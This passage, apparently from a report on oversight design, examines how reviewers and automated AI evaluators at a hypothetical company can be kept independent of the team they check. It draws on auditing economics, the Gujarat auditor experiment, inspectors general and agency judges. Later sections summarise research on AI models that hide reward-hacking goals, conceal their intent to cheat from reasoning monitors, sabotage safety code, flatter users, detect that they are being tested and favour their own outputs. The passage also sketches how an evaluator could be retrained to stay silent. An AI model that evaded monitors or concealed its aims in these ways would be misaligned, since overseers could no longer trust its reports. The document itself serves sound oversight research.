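Northmoor's appeal system depends on the person who rereads the dismissed flags. Suppose the security team hires this reviewer, sets the fee and can end the contract. Even with an intact log and a random sample, the reviewer may lose the work by upholding many flags, and can keep it by siding with the team on close calls. The committee would then be worse off than with no reviewer, because it would get a second signature on the same filtered report. Whoever plants the tests, keeps the second record of model calls or reads the withheld findings is open to the same pressure.

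### The price of silence

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole modelled a principal, an agent whose performance the principal can't observe, and a supervisor the principal employs to find out about it. At Northmoor the committee is the principal, the security team is the agent, and the reviewer is the supervisor. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of how the agent is doing and sometimes finds nothing. He can hide proof but can't forge it, so when he reports finding nothing, the principal can't tell whether he is hiding something, as with the silence of Dye's managers. If the proof would hurt the agent, the agent can offer the supervisor a share of what the agent saves when the proof stays hidden.

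In a simplified version, let B be what the team loses if a finding reaches the committee. A secret favour is usually worth less to the person who receives it than to the person who gives it, because they have to disguise it. Let k be the share of its value that survives, so the reviewer can gain at most kB by staying silent. In return the reviewer gives up any reward for reporting, w, and runs a risk q of losing an amount L if somebody discovers the concealment. A deal is possible only if

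kB > w + qL

Suppose a finding would delay a release and cost the managers $200,000 in bonuses. They can offer the reviewer favours to stay silent, but a favour is worth only 60% as much to the reviewer as it costs the managers, so the reviewer can gain up to $120,000. Suppose also that reporting earns no reward, and that a reviewer who stays silent has a 20% chance of being discovered and losing a career worth $400,000. Silence then costs the reviewer $80,000 on average. The managers can cover that loss with favours costing about $133,000, which is less than the bonuses they would lose.

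The committee can make the deal unprofitable in several ways. Raising the chance of discovery to 30% would bring the reviewer's expected loss to $120,000, which cancels the gain. A $40,000 reward for reporting would have the same effect. Northmoor could also reduce the managers' stake by not tying their bonuses to release dates. Tirole showed that the principal loses nothing by choosing contracts that make secret deals unprofitable, although they are more expensive than contracts for an incorruptible supervisor. Paying for each finding works in his model because the supervisor can't invent proof. A real reviewer paid this way might uphold doubtful flags.

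If the team employs the reviewer itself, it can influence the reviewer without making a secret deal, offering a bribe or breaking a rule. Suppose renewing the contract is worth $150,000 to the reviewer, and upholding an awkward finding cuts the chance of renewal from 90% to 50%. Honesty then costs the reviewer $60,000 on average.

The reviewer could also agree not to look at the evidence. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cases in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. A reviewer who never opens the awkward transcripts has no proof to hide and can truthfully report finding nothing. Bac and Kucuksenel found that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion if monitoring is likely to produce information with little effort. Rereading flags takes some effort, at 15 minutes each, so Northmoor's log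 should also record which flags the reviewer opened.

An automated evaluator has no use for money, but a team that controls its instructions can silence it without paying. Tirole's price therefore applies to the people around the evaluator, including those who approve its instructions or check its work.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chose and paid the auditor. The scheme had safeguards on paper. The regulator certified audit teams and could decertify them for false reports, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were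 evidently not taking all the measurements.

For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They took all 473 plants subject to this type of audit in two industrial regions, randomly put 233 under new rules and left 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the auditor reported. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, typically about ten days later. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next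 quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges repeat measurements at some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but in the repeat measurements, 59% were over it. Most of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

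Under the new rules this fell by around 80%, to about 5%. The auditors still reported suspiciously many particulate readings just below the limit, so the reform didn't end false reporting. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied, so better firms joining the scheme can't explain the result.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, according to a separate survey about six months after the last audits. The reduction was clear for water but not for air, and came mostly from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so honest audits put those plants at the greatest risk. The threat was credible because the regulator had cut off water or power to about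 one plant in ten in the year before the study.

The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because every plant under the new rules got the whole package. The researchers had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they argue that some would fail alone. Repeat measurements are a weak deterrent if plants still choose their auditor, because a reputation for leniency brings in work. Side payments can undermine a higher fee if there are no repeat measurements. The pollution levels that auditors reported under the new rules jumped when accuracy pay began, which is some separate evidence for it. But this compares one year with another, and other things may have changed.

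The old system is also a warning for AI. Despite its safeguards, its reports were unreliable because the plants chose and paid their own reviewers.

Repeat checks should be easier at Northmoor than at a factory in one respect, because a second reviewer can read exactly the same transcript as the first, while a factory's emissions vary from day to day. However, two honest reviewers may disagree about whether a transcript shows a violation, so Northmoor would need to know how often this happens before tying pay to agreement.

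### The dismissal of inspectors general

The Gujarat experiment didn't test what happens when someone powerful wants to remove a reviewer. US inspectors general have legal protection against interference in their audits, but the president can dismiss most of the senior ones if he gives Congress his reasons in writing 30 days beforehand.

The rule was already weak in 2020. President Trump dismissed Michael Atkinson, who had told Congress about the withheld whistleblower complaint, and gave little more explanation in his letter than that he had lost confidence in Atkinson. Atkinson went on leave immediately, so the notice period didn't keep him at work. In 2022 Congress restricted such leave and required a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons".

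On January 24, 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, with immediate effect. The emails cited changing priorities, and Congress received no advance notice. Eight of the officials sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but didn't reinstate the officials, reasoning that the president could give the proper notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

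The notice rule requires the president only to explain an inspector general's dismissal 30 days in advance, so a president who does this can still dismiss a competent official. Court cases about members of independent commissions, such as *Trump v. Slaughter*, concern a stronger protection, which requires the president to have good cause for a dismissal. The notice rule is useful because the 30 days give the inspector general time to finish a report and Congress time to ask questions. A ruling eight months after the dismissals took effect could not restore that time.

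A government can also disrupt the work of inspectors general without dismissing anyone, by withholding money. From October 1, 2025, the White House budget office withheld funds from the council that supports inspectors general across the government. Several inspectors general's websites went offline, including pages for reporting fraud. The budget office accused inspectors general of corruption and partisanship. Two senior Republican senators, Susan Collins and Charles Grassley, objected, and the office later released part of the money. The inspectors general's offices have carried on under acting heads and new appointees.

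### Who pays the human assessors of AI companies

METR can afford to refuse payment for its assessments because donors fund it. According to CNBC (2026), METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff.

Refusing fees doesn't remove an evaluator's other ties to the companies it assesses. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its assessments had close personal relationships with AI company staff. It has recently adopted a conflict of interest policy that weighs possible bias against the skills it needs. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have come into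 contact with those they assess. Disclosure is probably the best that a small field can do about friendships, but METR still needs companies to invite it back.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside Anthropic to test its safeguards. CNBC reports that Anthropic is paying for this work directly because of its importance and urgency, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

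That kind of conflict has a well-known precedent. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited, and ignored signs of fraud. Nothing suggests that Faculty's staff have done anything similar. But an unfavourable report could put Accenture's larger business with Anthropic at risk, and readers can't easily tell how much that risk affects the assessors.

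Companies also have an interest in who assesses them. A company that lets outsiders read its source code has good reason to reject someone it considers a security risk, but it could use the same power to reject someone strict. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that security checks be left to an oversight body. The company could still challenge an assessor, but only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications.

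### OpenAI's dismissal of three employees

Assessors also rely on what a company's employees tell them, and the company can dismiss those employees. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees. A spokesperson told CNBC they had been "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak up, and that some worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders.

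OpenAI disputed this account. It said it was committed to bringing in outside assessors and was finalising their contracts, which it announced about a month later.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an assessor something the assessor ought to know, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly when the disclosure embarrasses it. To judge between them, an outsider would need to know what the employees accessed, whom they told, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches that didn't involve assessors, none of which is public.

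Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the employees, others who know only that colleagues talked to evaluators and then lost their jobs may decide to stay silent. OpenAI could reduce that risk by stating which information employees may give to an approved assessor without asking first. An outside body could also review the dismissal of anyone who had recently spoken to an assessor. It could do this without disclosing the company's secrets, and if the company had a sound reason for the dismissal, outside confirmation would help it.

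### Comparing the remedies

The main proposals change who chooses the reviewer, who pays, or both.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor hired by the company | The company | The company | Strict assessors lose work |
| Non-profit that refuses fees | The company, by invitation | Donors | The company can stop inviting it |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Companies, through the fund | Companies may leave if contributions are voluntary |
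| Random assignment | A draw among qualified assessors | A central pool | Needs enough qualified assessors |
| Licensed verification body | Depends on the law | Depends on the law | Companies may shop for a lenient one |
| Resident public supervisor | A public authority | Usually fees on the industry | The supervisor may grow too close to the company |

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading AI company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund. They estimate this at about $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 levels. An independent non-profit would run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period. Even if five companies each paid the lower amount, the fund would receive $50 million a year, several times what METR received in 2024.

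Contributions to that fund would be voluntary at first, so a company could threaten to leave after a bad report. Kalkar and colleagues want a law to make payment compulsory, as it is for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US listed companies and collects fees from those companies. They would also separate the body that licenses assessors from the administrator that assigns and pays them. Assessors would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

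Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals about what the company removes from its social networks. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years. The trust holds the members' contracts, and its trustees must approve any termination. This protects individual members well, but the board will survive only if Meta keeps adding money.

Random assignment would be harder to arrange for AI companies than for Gujarat's factories. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. If just two of them can examine a model's biological capabilities, choosing between them at random changes little, and a company would soon know both. Random selection from a short list of qualified assessors is still better than letting the company choose, because an assessor that can't count on repeat business from any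 one company gains less from a reputation for leniency.

Fathom has promoted licensed bodies, called independent verification organisations, that would test whether AI companies meet set safety criteria. Freedman argues that without government oversight, assessors that depend on AI companies for revenue may start approving everything. A licence gives the government a way to punish this. But Gujarat's auditors also had certificates to lose, so a licence does little if companies still choose and pay their assessors and nobody repeats the tests.

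The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, stations examiners full-time at the largest national banks. The banks fund the regulator through compulsory fees, but they can't choose or dismiss the examiners, and the regulator can order a bank to change what it does. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this authority with the position of AI evaluators, who can look and warn but can't stop anything. The paper proposes an outside supervisor with the power to stop a company's work, set up by contract at first and later by law. It notes that bank supervision also began with an agreement among the banks being supervised, before statutes made it binding.

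A resident supervisor may still become too sympathetic to the company. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner it had placed at Goldman Sachs. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a finding that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. The Reserve Bank denied dismissing her for that reason, and a court threw out her lawsuit. An internal review in 2009 had found that the Reserve Bank's supervisors were too deferential to banks. A reviewer on a public payroll may therefore still risk dismissal, because the regulator may itself want to avoid conflict with the company.

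### What the new state laws require

Three state laws passed in 2026 deal with the independence of assessors, and Kalkar and colleagues summarise them.

| Law | What it requires | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Verification organisations must obtain a state designation by 2028. Developers don't have to use one. | Applicants must demonstrate independence, expertise and documented methods. |
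| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029. | The summary gives no separate test. |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. | Auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies. |

Illinois has the strongest rule of the three because developers can't avoid an audit. California's SB 813 is closer to a quality mark, and a developer that dislikes the designated organisations can ignore them. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both California bills, according to CNBC.

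None of these provisions, as summarised, stops the developer from choosing its own assessor. A requirement of financial independence could rule out an assessor that holds shares in the company, but every paid auditor has some financial interest in being hired again. The Illinois rule would do much more if regulators interpreted it as requiring payment through a fund.

Kalkar and colleagues list no provision on automated evaluators in any of the three laws. The laws regulate developers and the organisations that assess them, so they would cover an automated evaluator only as one of an assessor's tools. That could leave a large gap, because an auditor in Illinois might take no money from a developer and still do most of its reading with the developer's own model, on free computing time, as METR and Redwood's researchers did in the Hugging Face investigation. The auditor would be financially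 independent in the ordinary sense, but the developer could still affect the result by changing the model or limiting how much it could read. An independence test for AI audits should therefore also cover who supplies the evaluator and who pays for its computing.

### A reviewer for Northmoor

Northmoor is too small for its own pooled fund or resident supervisor, but it can copy parts of both. The outside assessor that already receives notices of unresolved halts could keep a list of six qualified reviewers and draw one at random for a two-year term. Northmoor could object to a reviewer only for a documented conflict of interest or security risk, and the assessor would decide whether the objection was sound. Reviewers could not sell Northmoor any other service during their term or for a year afterwards.

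At the start of the term, the company would deposit the reviewer's full pay with a third party, so that dismissing the reviewer early would save the company no money. It would also deposit enough money to run the evaluator at its current workload. Otherwise the security team could leave the reviewer in place and still limit the evaluator by cutting its computing budget. Only the safety committee could dismiss the reviewer, by a recorded vote, after sending its reasons to the outside assessor 30 days in advance. The reviewer would keep working during those 30 days, with full access to the log, unless there was evidence of a serious security breach. In that case, the assessor would draw a temporary replacement from the same list.

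A second reviewer from the list would recheck a random fifth of the first reviewer's decisions. In a week with 44 reread flags, the second reviewer would recheck about nine, which would take a little over two hours. If the first reviewer wrongly dismissed all six of the hidden findings with high ratings, the recheck would have about a 74% chance of including at least one of them. If only one finding was buried, the chance would be 20%, which was too low to prevent the deal with the managers in the earlier example. The second reviewer should therefore recheck at least a third of the decisions about any product close to release, where the managers have the most to gain from the reviewer's silence.

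## Where comparisons with judges and inspectors fail

Northmoor's new rules protect the reviewer's pay and contract. The automated evaluator has neither, so the committee has to protect its judgment another way. The closest precedent is a group of American officials who decide cases for the agency that employs them and often have to rule that it should pay.

### Judges who work for the agency

Administrative law judges hear disputes inside US federal agencies. At the Social Security Administration, a state office first decides whether someone is disabled enough to receive benefits. A person whose claim fails can eventually ask an administrative law judge to consider it afresh, with new evidence and witnesses. The agency employs the judge and also pays any benefits the judge awards.

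*Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (1984), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes how federal law protected administrative law judges. A separate agency set their pay without regard to their employer's ratings, and they received no performance appraisals or bonuses. Their employer had to assign cases in rotation where possible, which made it hard to send an awkward case to a compliant judge. Nobody could discuss the facts of a case with a judge in private. To dismiss a judge, the employer had to show good cause at a hearing before the Merit Systems Protection Board, which handles federal employment disputes. But judges had to follow their employer on law and policy, and its Appeals Council could overturn their decisions.

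In 1980 Congress was worried about how often judges awarded benefits and how much their rates differed, so it told the agency to resume reviewing judges' decisions on its own initiative. The agency began its "Bellmon Review" in October 1981. It selected the 106 judges, about 13% of the total, who awarded benefits in at least 70% of their cases. It planned to check every award they made, but didn't check their refusals. A senior official, Louis Hays, warned that he would consider "other steps" if a judge's performance did not improve, and the judges understood this as a threat of disciplinary action.

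The agency concentrated on awards because a study had found more mistakes among the awards of judges with high award rates, and because claimants could appeal against refusals while nobody appealed against awards. But checking only awards pushes judges towards refusing benefits. A judge who awarded benefits too easily would hear from the Appeals Council, while one who refused them too easily would hear nothing unless the claimant appealed. One judge testified that he had felt compelled to decide cases defensively.

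Judge Joyce Hens Green found that the agency had an "unjustifiable preoccupation with allowance rates", meaning the share of cases in which judges awarded benefits. There was no evidence that any judge had knowingly given in to the pressure, but she thought it might have affected some close cases. She concluded that the programme violated at least the spirit of the law, but ruled for the agency because it had already changed the programme. It had stopped selecting judges for review by their allowance rates in April 1982, and in June 1984 it replaced reviews of individual judges with a larger random sample. The random sample was fairer to judges, but GAO later reported that it delayed favourable decisions for some claimants, often by a month or so and sometimes by several.

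The pressure may also have affected the Appeals Council, which did the checking. In *W.C. v. Bowen* (1987), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cited the programme's effect on the council's impartiality as a reason not to reinstate the council's decisions.

Some judges needed correction. In Fort Smith, Arkansas, judges awarded benefits in about 90% of cases, and reviewers found serious faults in their decisions. One judge had been relying on court cases that predated the agency's current rules, and his decisions improved markedly after training. A rule protecting him from all correction would have preserved his mistakes.

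In *Nash v. Bowen* (1989), the Second Circuit tried to separate correction from interference. Simon Nash, a judge in Buffalo, had challenged measures that the agency introduced to clear a backlog of more than 100,000 cases. The appeals court allowed the agency to review closed cases to improve judges' work, provided it didn't directly interfere with pending ones outside the normal appeals process. The agency could also set a goal of 26 decisions every four weeks, because the goal was reasonable and flexible and didn't dictate what judges decided. The court said that forcing judges to award benefits less often would clearly infringe their independence, but the trial court had found no direct pressure to keep to a fixed award rate.

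The evidence was more mixed than that finding suggests. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, which defended the agency, acknowledged pressure over these rates in New Orleans. It attributed the problem to local circumstances and pointed out that a superior had reprimanded the judge in charge.

Even administrative law judges' protection from dismissal is now in doubt. In *Multilayer Restrictions on the Removal of Administrative Law Judges* (2025), the U.S. Department of Justice told Congress that it considered the protection unconstitutional and would no longer defend it. The Merit Systems Protection Board later held that the government could dismiss two immigration judges at will. Immigration judges are a separate group, but Bloomberg Government's *Agency Judges' Job Protections Take Hit in Boost for Trump Power* (2026) quotes an employment lawyer who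 expects the ruling to extend to all administrative law judges. The full Federal Circuit, another appeals court, has agreed to hear the two judges' challenge, according to Law360's *Full Fed. Circ. To Hear Immigration Judges' Firing Challenge*.

In June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause (National Law Review, *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor*, 2026). Lawmakers argue in a brief that this decision covers only top officials and doesn't settle the immigration judges' case (described in *Federal Workforce Caucus Co-Chairs File Amicus Brief Defending Civil Service Protections*, Senator Van Hollen's office).

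*MSPB Strikes Down Tenure Protections for Immigration Judges* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) argues that Congress may protect lower officials from dismissal because their superiors can still overrule their decisions. By the same reasoning, if Northmoor's security team can openly overrule a finding, with its reasons on record, it has less need for the power to change the evaluator that produced it.

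### Which safeguards stop working

| What a supervisor can do to an automated evaluator | Human safeguard that stops working |
|---|---|
| Retrain or replace it without a hearing | Tenure, which requires a good reason for dismissal |
| Run several copies and keep the answer it prefers | Rotation of cases, with one judge responsible for each decision |
| Withhold the context that would reveal a gap | The judge's power to demand documents and question witnesses |
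| Erase what it learned in earlier runs | An inspector's long experience of the same organisation |
| Order it to leave something out, with no risk that it will quit | Resignation, which outsiders may notice |
| Make it produce a misleading report at no cost to the evaluator | Professional reputation and legal liability |

A dismissed judge leaves an empty post and can sue, whereas an AI evaluator can keep the same name after retraining, and nobody is left to complain on behalf of the old version. The people who ordered the retraining can still be liable, but only if somebody can show what they changed.

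The appeals court in *Nash* distinguished teaching from closed cases, which it allowed, from interfering with pending ones. That distinction also fails for AI evaluators. A judge can read a reviewer's criticism of a closed case and still depart from it in the next one. But if Northmoor retrains its evaluator on corrected versions of old transcripts, the training directly changes how the evaluator treats every new transcript, which can have the same effect as interfering with pending cases.

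An evaluator without memory has a harder time noticing repeated suppression. If the team withheld a finding about the same product every week for ten weeks, a human inspector would probably become suspicious within a month. An evaluator that starts each week with no record of the last one would find the problem ten times and never learn that the committee hadn't heard about it. Northmoor could give the evaluator its earlier reports, but the team would then choose which ones the evaluator saw.

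### Do models learn to please their graders?

Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly. This can produce sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear even when it is wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model much more flattering, and withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. Its standard tests before release had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

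*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a more deliberate version of the problem. The researchers gave a model documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. They then rewarded it for exploiting many of these biases and trained it to hide its aim of exploiting them. The model also exploited biases it hadn't been rewarded for exploiting. Three of four teams of human auditors uncovered the aim. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. Because the researchers created the tendency on purpose, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces it.

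Penalties can also change what a model writes without changing what it does. OpenAI researchers tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model on coding tasks while a second model checked its written reasoning for signs of cheating. In one comparison, this monitor caught 95% of the cheating, while a monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60%. But when the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to keep cheating without writing down its intention.

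Training can also make a model less reliable at helping to build evaluators. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model information about how to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating earned rewards. When they later asked it to work on code for AI safety research, including a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but some of the bad behaviour remained when it worked as an agent. A test that resembles the training may therefore miss the problem.

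These experiments show that training can teach a model to satisfy whoever scores it, and that the model's answers may not reveal this. None of them trained an evaluator to overlook its own supervisor's violations.

### How retraining could teach an evaluator to stay silent

Northmoor could unintentionally train its evaluator to censor itself. At the low threshold, the evaluator raises 240 flags a week, of which 200 are false alarms, and misses ten of the 50 violations. If the security team retrains it on the flags that staff have checked, the training data will include the 200 false alarms but none of the ten missed violations, because nobody has found them. Like the judges under Bellmon Review, the evaluator would be corrected only for errors in one direction.

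Random checks of unflagged transcripts would help, but they would be slow. The other 9,760 transcripts contain the ten missed violations, so a reader would have to check 976 of them, on average, to find one, which would take about 244 hours at 15 minutes each. Planted violations provide the missing examples with less work.

A dishonest team could do more damage. If it labels ten real findings about the product close to release as false alarms, the evaluator will be trained on real violations presented as harmless. After enough retraining, it may stop flagging similar ones. The team would then have no such findings to suppress, so the log of raw findings would match the report, there would be no dismissed flag to appeal, and a filter that compares the evaluator's output with the published version would find no difference.

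Somebody could still notice the narrowing by running the old version on the same transcripts or by planting violations of the same kind. The log should therefore also include every example used for retraining and the name of whoever labelled it. Someone outside the team should relabel a random sample of these examples before retraining starts.

Nobody has publicly documented this kind of self-censorship in a deployed automated evaluator. The closest known cases involve chatbots. *R1dacted* (2025) studied how DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, handles topics politically sensitive in China. The model refused to answer questions that other models answered, even when the researchers ran it themselves, so the restriction was in the model rather than in a filter on the company's website. Outsiders could see these refusals by putting the same question to several models, but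 they have nothing to compare when an internal evaluator fails to raise a flag.

### Evaluators that favour their own family

An AI judge may be lenient simply because the text it judges resembles its own. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of nine AI judges with expert human ratings of more than 5,000 answers, to separate bias from real differences in quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings justified, and they also favoured answers from their developers' other models.

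An AI evaluator's preference for its own answers is sometimes justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming, with answers the researchers could check. Stronger models often preferred their own answers because those answers were correct. But when a strong model's own answer was wrong, the model was especially likely to prefer it anyway. Having the model reason at length before judging reduced this harmful preference.

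How the supervisor presents the material also matters. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested AI monitors on coding and the use of software tools. The monitors missed more risky or incorrect actions when an action appeared in the conversation as the monitor's own previous turn than when a user presented the same action for review. Telling the monitor that the action was its own did not have this effect by itself. Northmoor should therefore have its evaluator read each transcript in a fresh conversation, rather than ask a coding agent to review its own work at the end of a job.

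These studies mostly concern ratings and short tasks. Similarity between related models might explain why the analysis agents in the Hugging Face investigation often adopted the point of view of the OpenAI agents they were reading. But a model from another developer might have made the same mistake, and the investigators did not make that comparison.

### What a model allows that an inspector doesn't

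The Social Security Administration used allowance rates partly because it had no better measure at first. Two judges with different rates had usually heard different cases, so the rates alone could not show which judge was wrong. Northmoor, by contrast, can freeze its evaluator and give two versions the same transcripts. Fatigue, memory of the earlier test and knowledge of the other version's decisions don't affect the results.

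A company can also run far more tests on an AI evaluator than any human inspector would tolerate. If the evaluator catches 24 of 30 planted violations, its true catch rate could plausibly be up to 14 percentage points above or below 80%. If it catches 800 of 1,000, the margin shrinks to about 2.5 points. The company can therefore detect a modest decline that it would miss in a human inspector's work.

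Some tests are possible only with a model. To find out whether the evaluator is lenient towards the product close to release, the committee could copy 1,000 transcripts of other products committing violations and change only the product's name in the copies to that of the one close to release. Suppose the evaluator flags 80% of the originals and 74% of the copies. A difference that large would very rarely occur by chance, and only the name has changed. The test would not work on a human inspector, who would recognise the copies.

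However, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2025) reports that training OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly against instructions cut its rate of covert actions in tests from 13% to 0.4%. The trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and this awareness accounted for part of the improvement. A thousand artificial tests can therefore give a precise estimate of how a model behaves when it suspects a test, rather than how it behaves in ordinary use. Tests made by slightly changing real transcripts are safer than invented ones.

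### A fixed version in outside hands

The nearest equivalent to a judge's tenure is a version of the evaluator that the supervisor can't alter. An outside custodian would hold a copy of the model's weights, instructions, threshold, settings and surrounding software. Each month, the custodian could run this version on 500 randomly chosen Northmoor transcripts and compare its flags with those in the log.

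This only works if the custodian can run the model. A large developer may refuse to let its weights leave the company, because a thief could copy them. It could instead keep the weights on its premises, deposit their hash with the custodian and let the custodian run the model there under supervision. If Northmoor rents the model from a provider, the contract should require the provider to keep that version available for a fixed period, perhaps two years.

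Custody also preserves any bias the evaluator started with. If Northmoor trains a lenient evaluator and then deposits it, every later run will match the lenient original, as if the agency had appointed a compliant judge for life. Outsiders should test the evaluator thoroughly before the deposit, when finding a fault can still keep the company from using it.

Freezing a version with known faults also has drawbacks. Suppose that each week the old version catches 40 of the 50 violations and raises 200 false alarms, while a new version would catch 45 and raise only 100. If Northmoor waits four weeks for permission to switch, it misses 20 violations that the new version would have caught and spends 100 extra hours checking false alarms. A frozen evaluator is also easier to evade. Staff may learn what it overlooks, and a developer that trains its agents against it may teach them to avoid triggering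 its alarms, as OpenAI's model learned to hide its intention to cheat.

Northmoor could avoid most of these problems by letting the team add a new evaluator at any time but requiring approval before it withdraws the old one. Both versions would run during those four weeks, and staff would check flags from either. The company would pay for more computing and check more false alarms, but it wouldn't have to choose between a faulty evaluator and an untested one. If the old version is leaking data, the team can stop it under the halt procedure and use the new one in the meantime.

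### Approval before a change

Requiring approval for every small edit would soon halt the work. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, addresses a similar problem in government agencies that use AI to help make decisions. He proposes a "material-model-change trigger", which would specify when an update to a system amounts to changing the rule it applies. The agency would have to follow a formal process before making such an update. Each system would also have a dossier recording its purpose, evaluations, monitoring and versions.

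For Northmoor, the trigger should depend on a change's effect, not on how the team describes it, because the team might call a more lenient prompt a correction of style. The reviewer could run both versions on 1,000 planted violations the team has never seen. If the catch rate fell by five points or more, or the evaluator became noticeably more lenient towards any one product, the committee would have to approve the change. Smaller changes could go ahead with an entry in the log. Small changes could add up, so the reviewer should always compare the new version with the last one the committee approved.

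The reviewer should keep these tests secret and regularly replace some of them, so that the team can't train the evaluator to pass them. The committee should also have to give reasons for a refusal and decide within, say, five working days, because slow approval would leave known faults in place.

Caputo would also have courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI systems against set standards, which he calls "deference to audit". The same approach would suit a board committee, whose members can't judge whether a prompt is well written but can check whether a qualified outsider ran the required tests. But the committee might then approve any change that comes with a certificate. The audit report should therefore include examples of violations that the old version caught and the new one missed, so that committee members can read them.

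### Several evaluators from different developers

If Northmoor uses evaluators from three developers, a team that retrains one of them can't stop the other two from reporting violations. The benefit depends on how often the evaluators miss the same violations. Suppose each evaluator misses 20% of the 50 violations each week. If their errors are independent, all three miss only 0.8% of violations, or less than one every two weeks. But suppose all three are unable to detect the same 10% of violations, and the rest of their errors are independent. Each evaluator still misses 20%, but together they miss about 10%, or five a week.

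Shared errors appear to be common among AI models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with three wrong options, wrong answers picked at random would match only a third of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that AI judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own.

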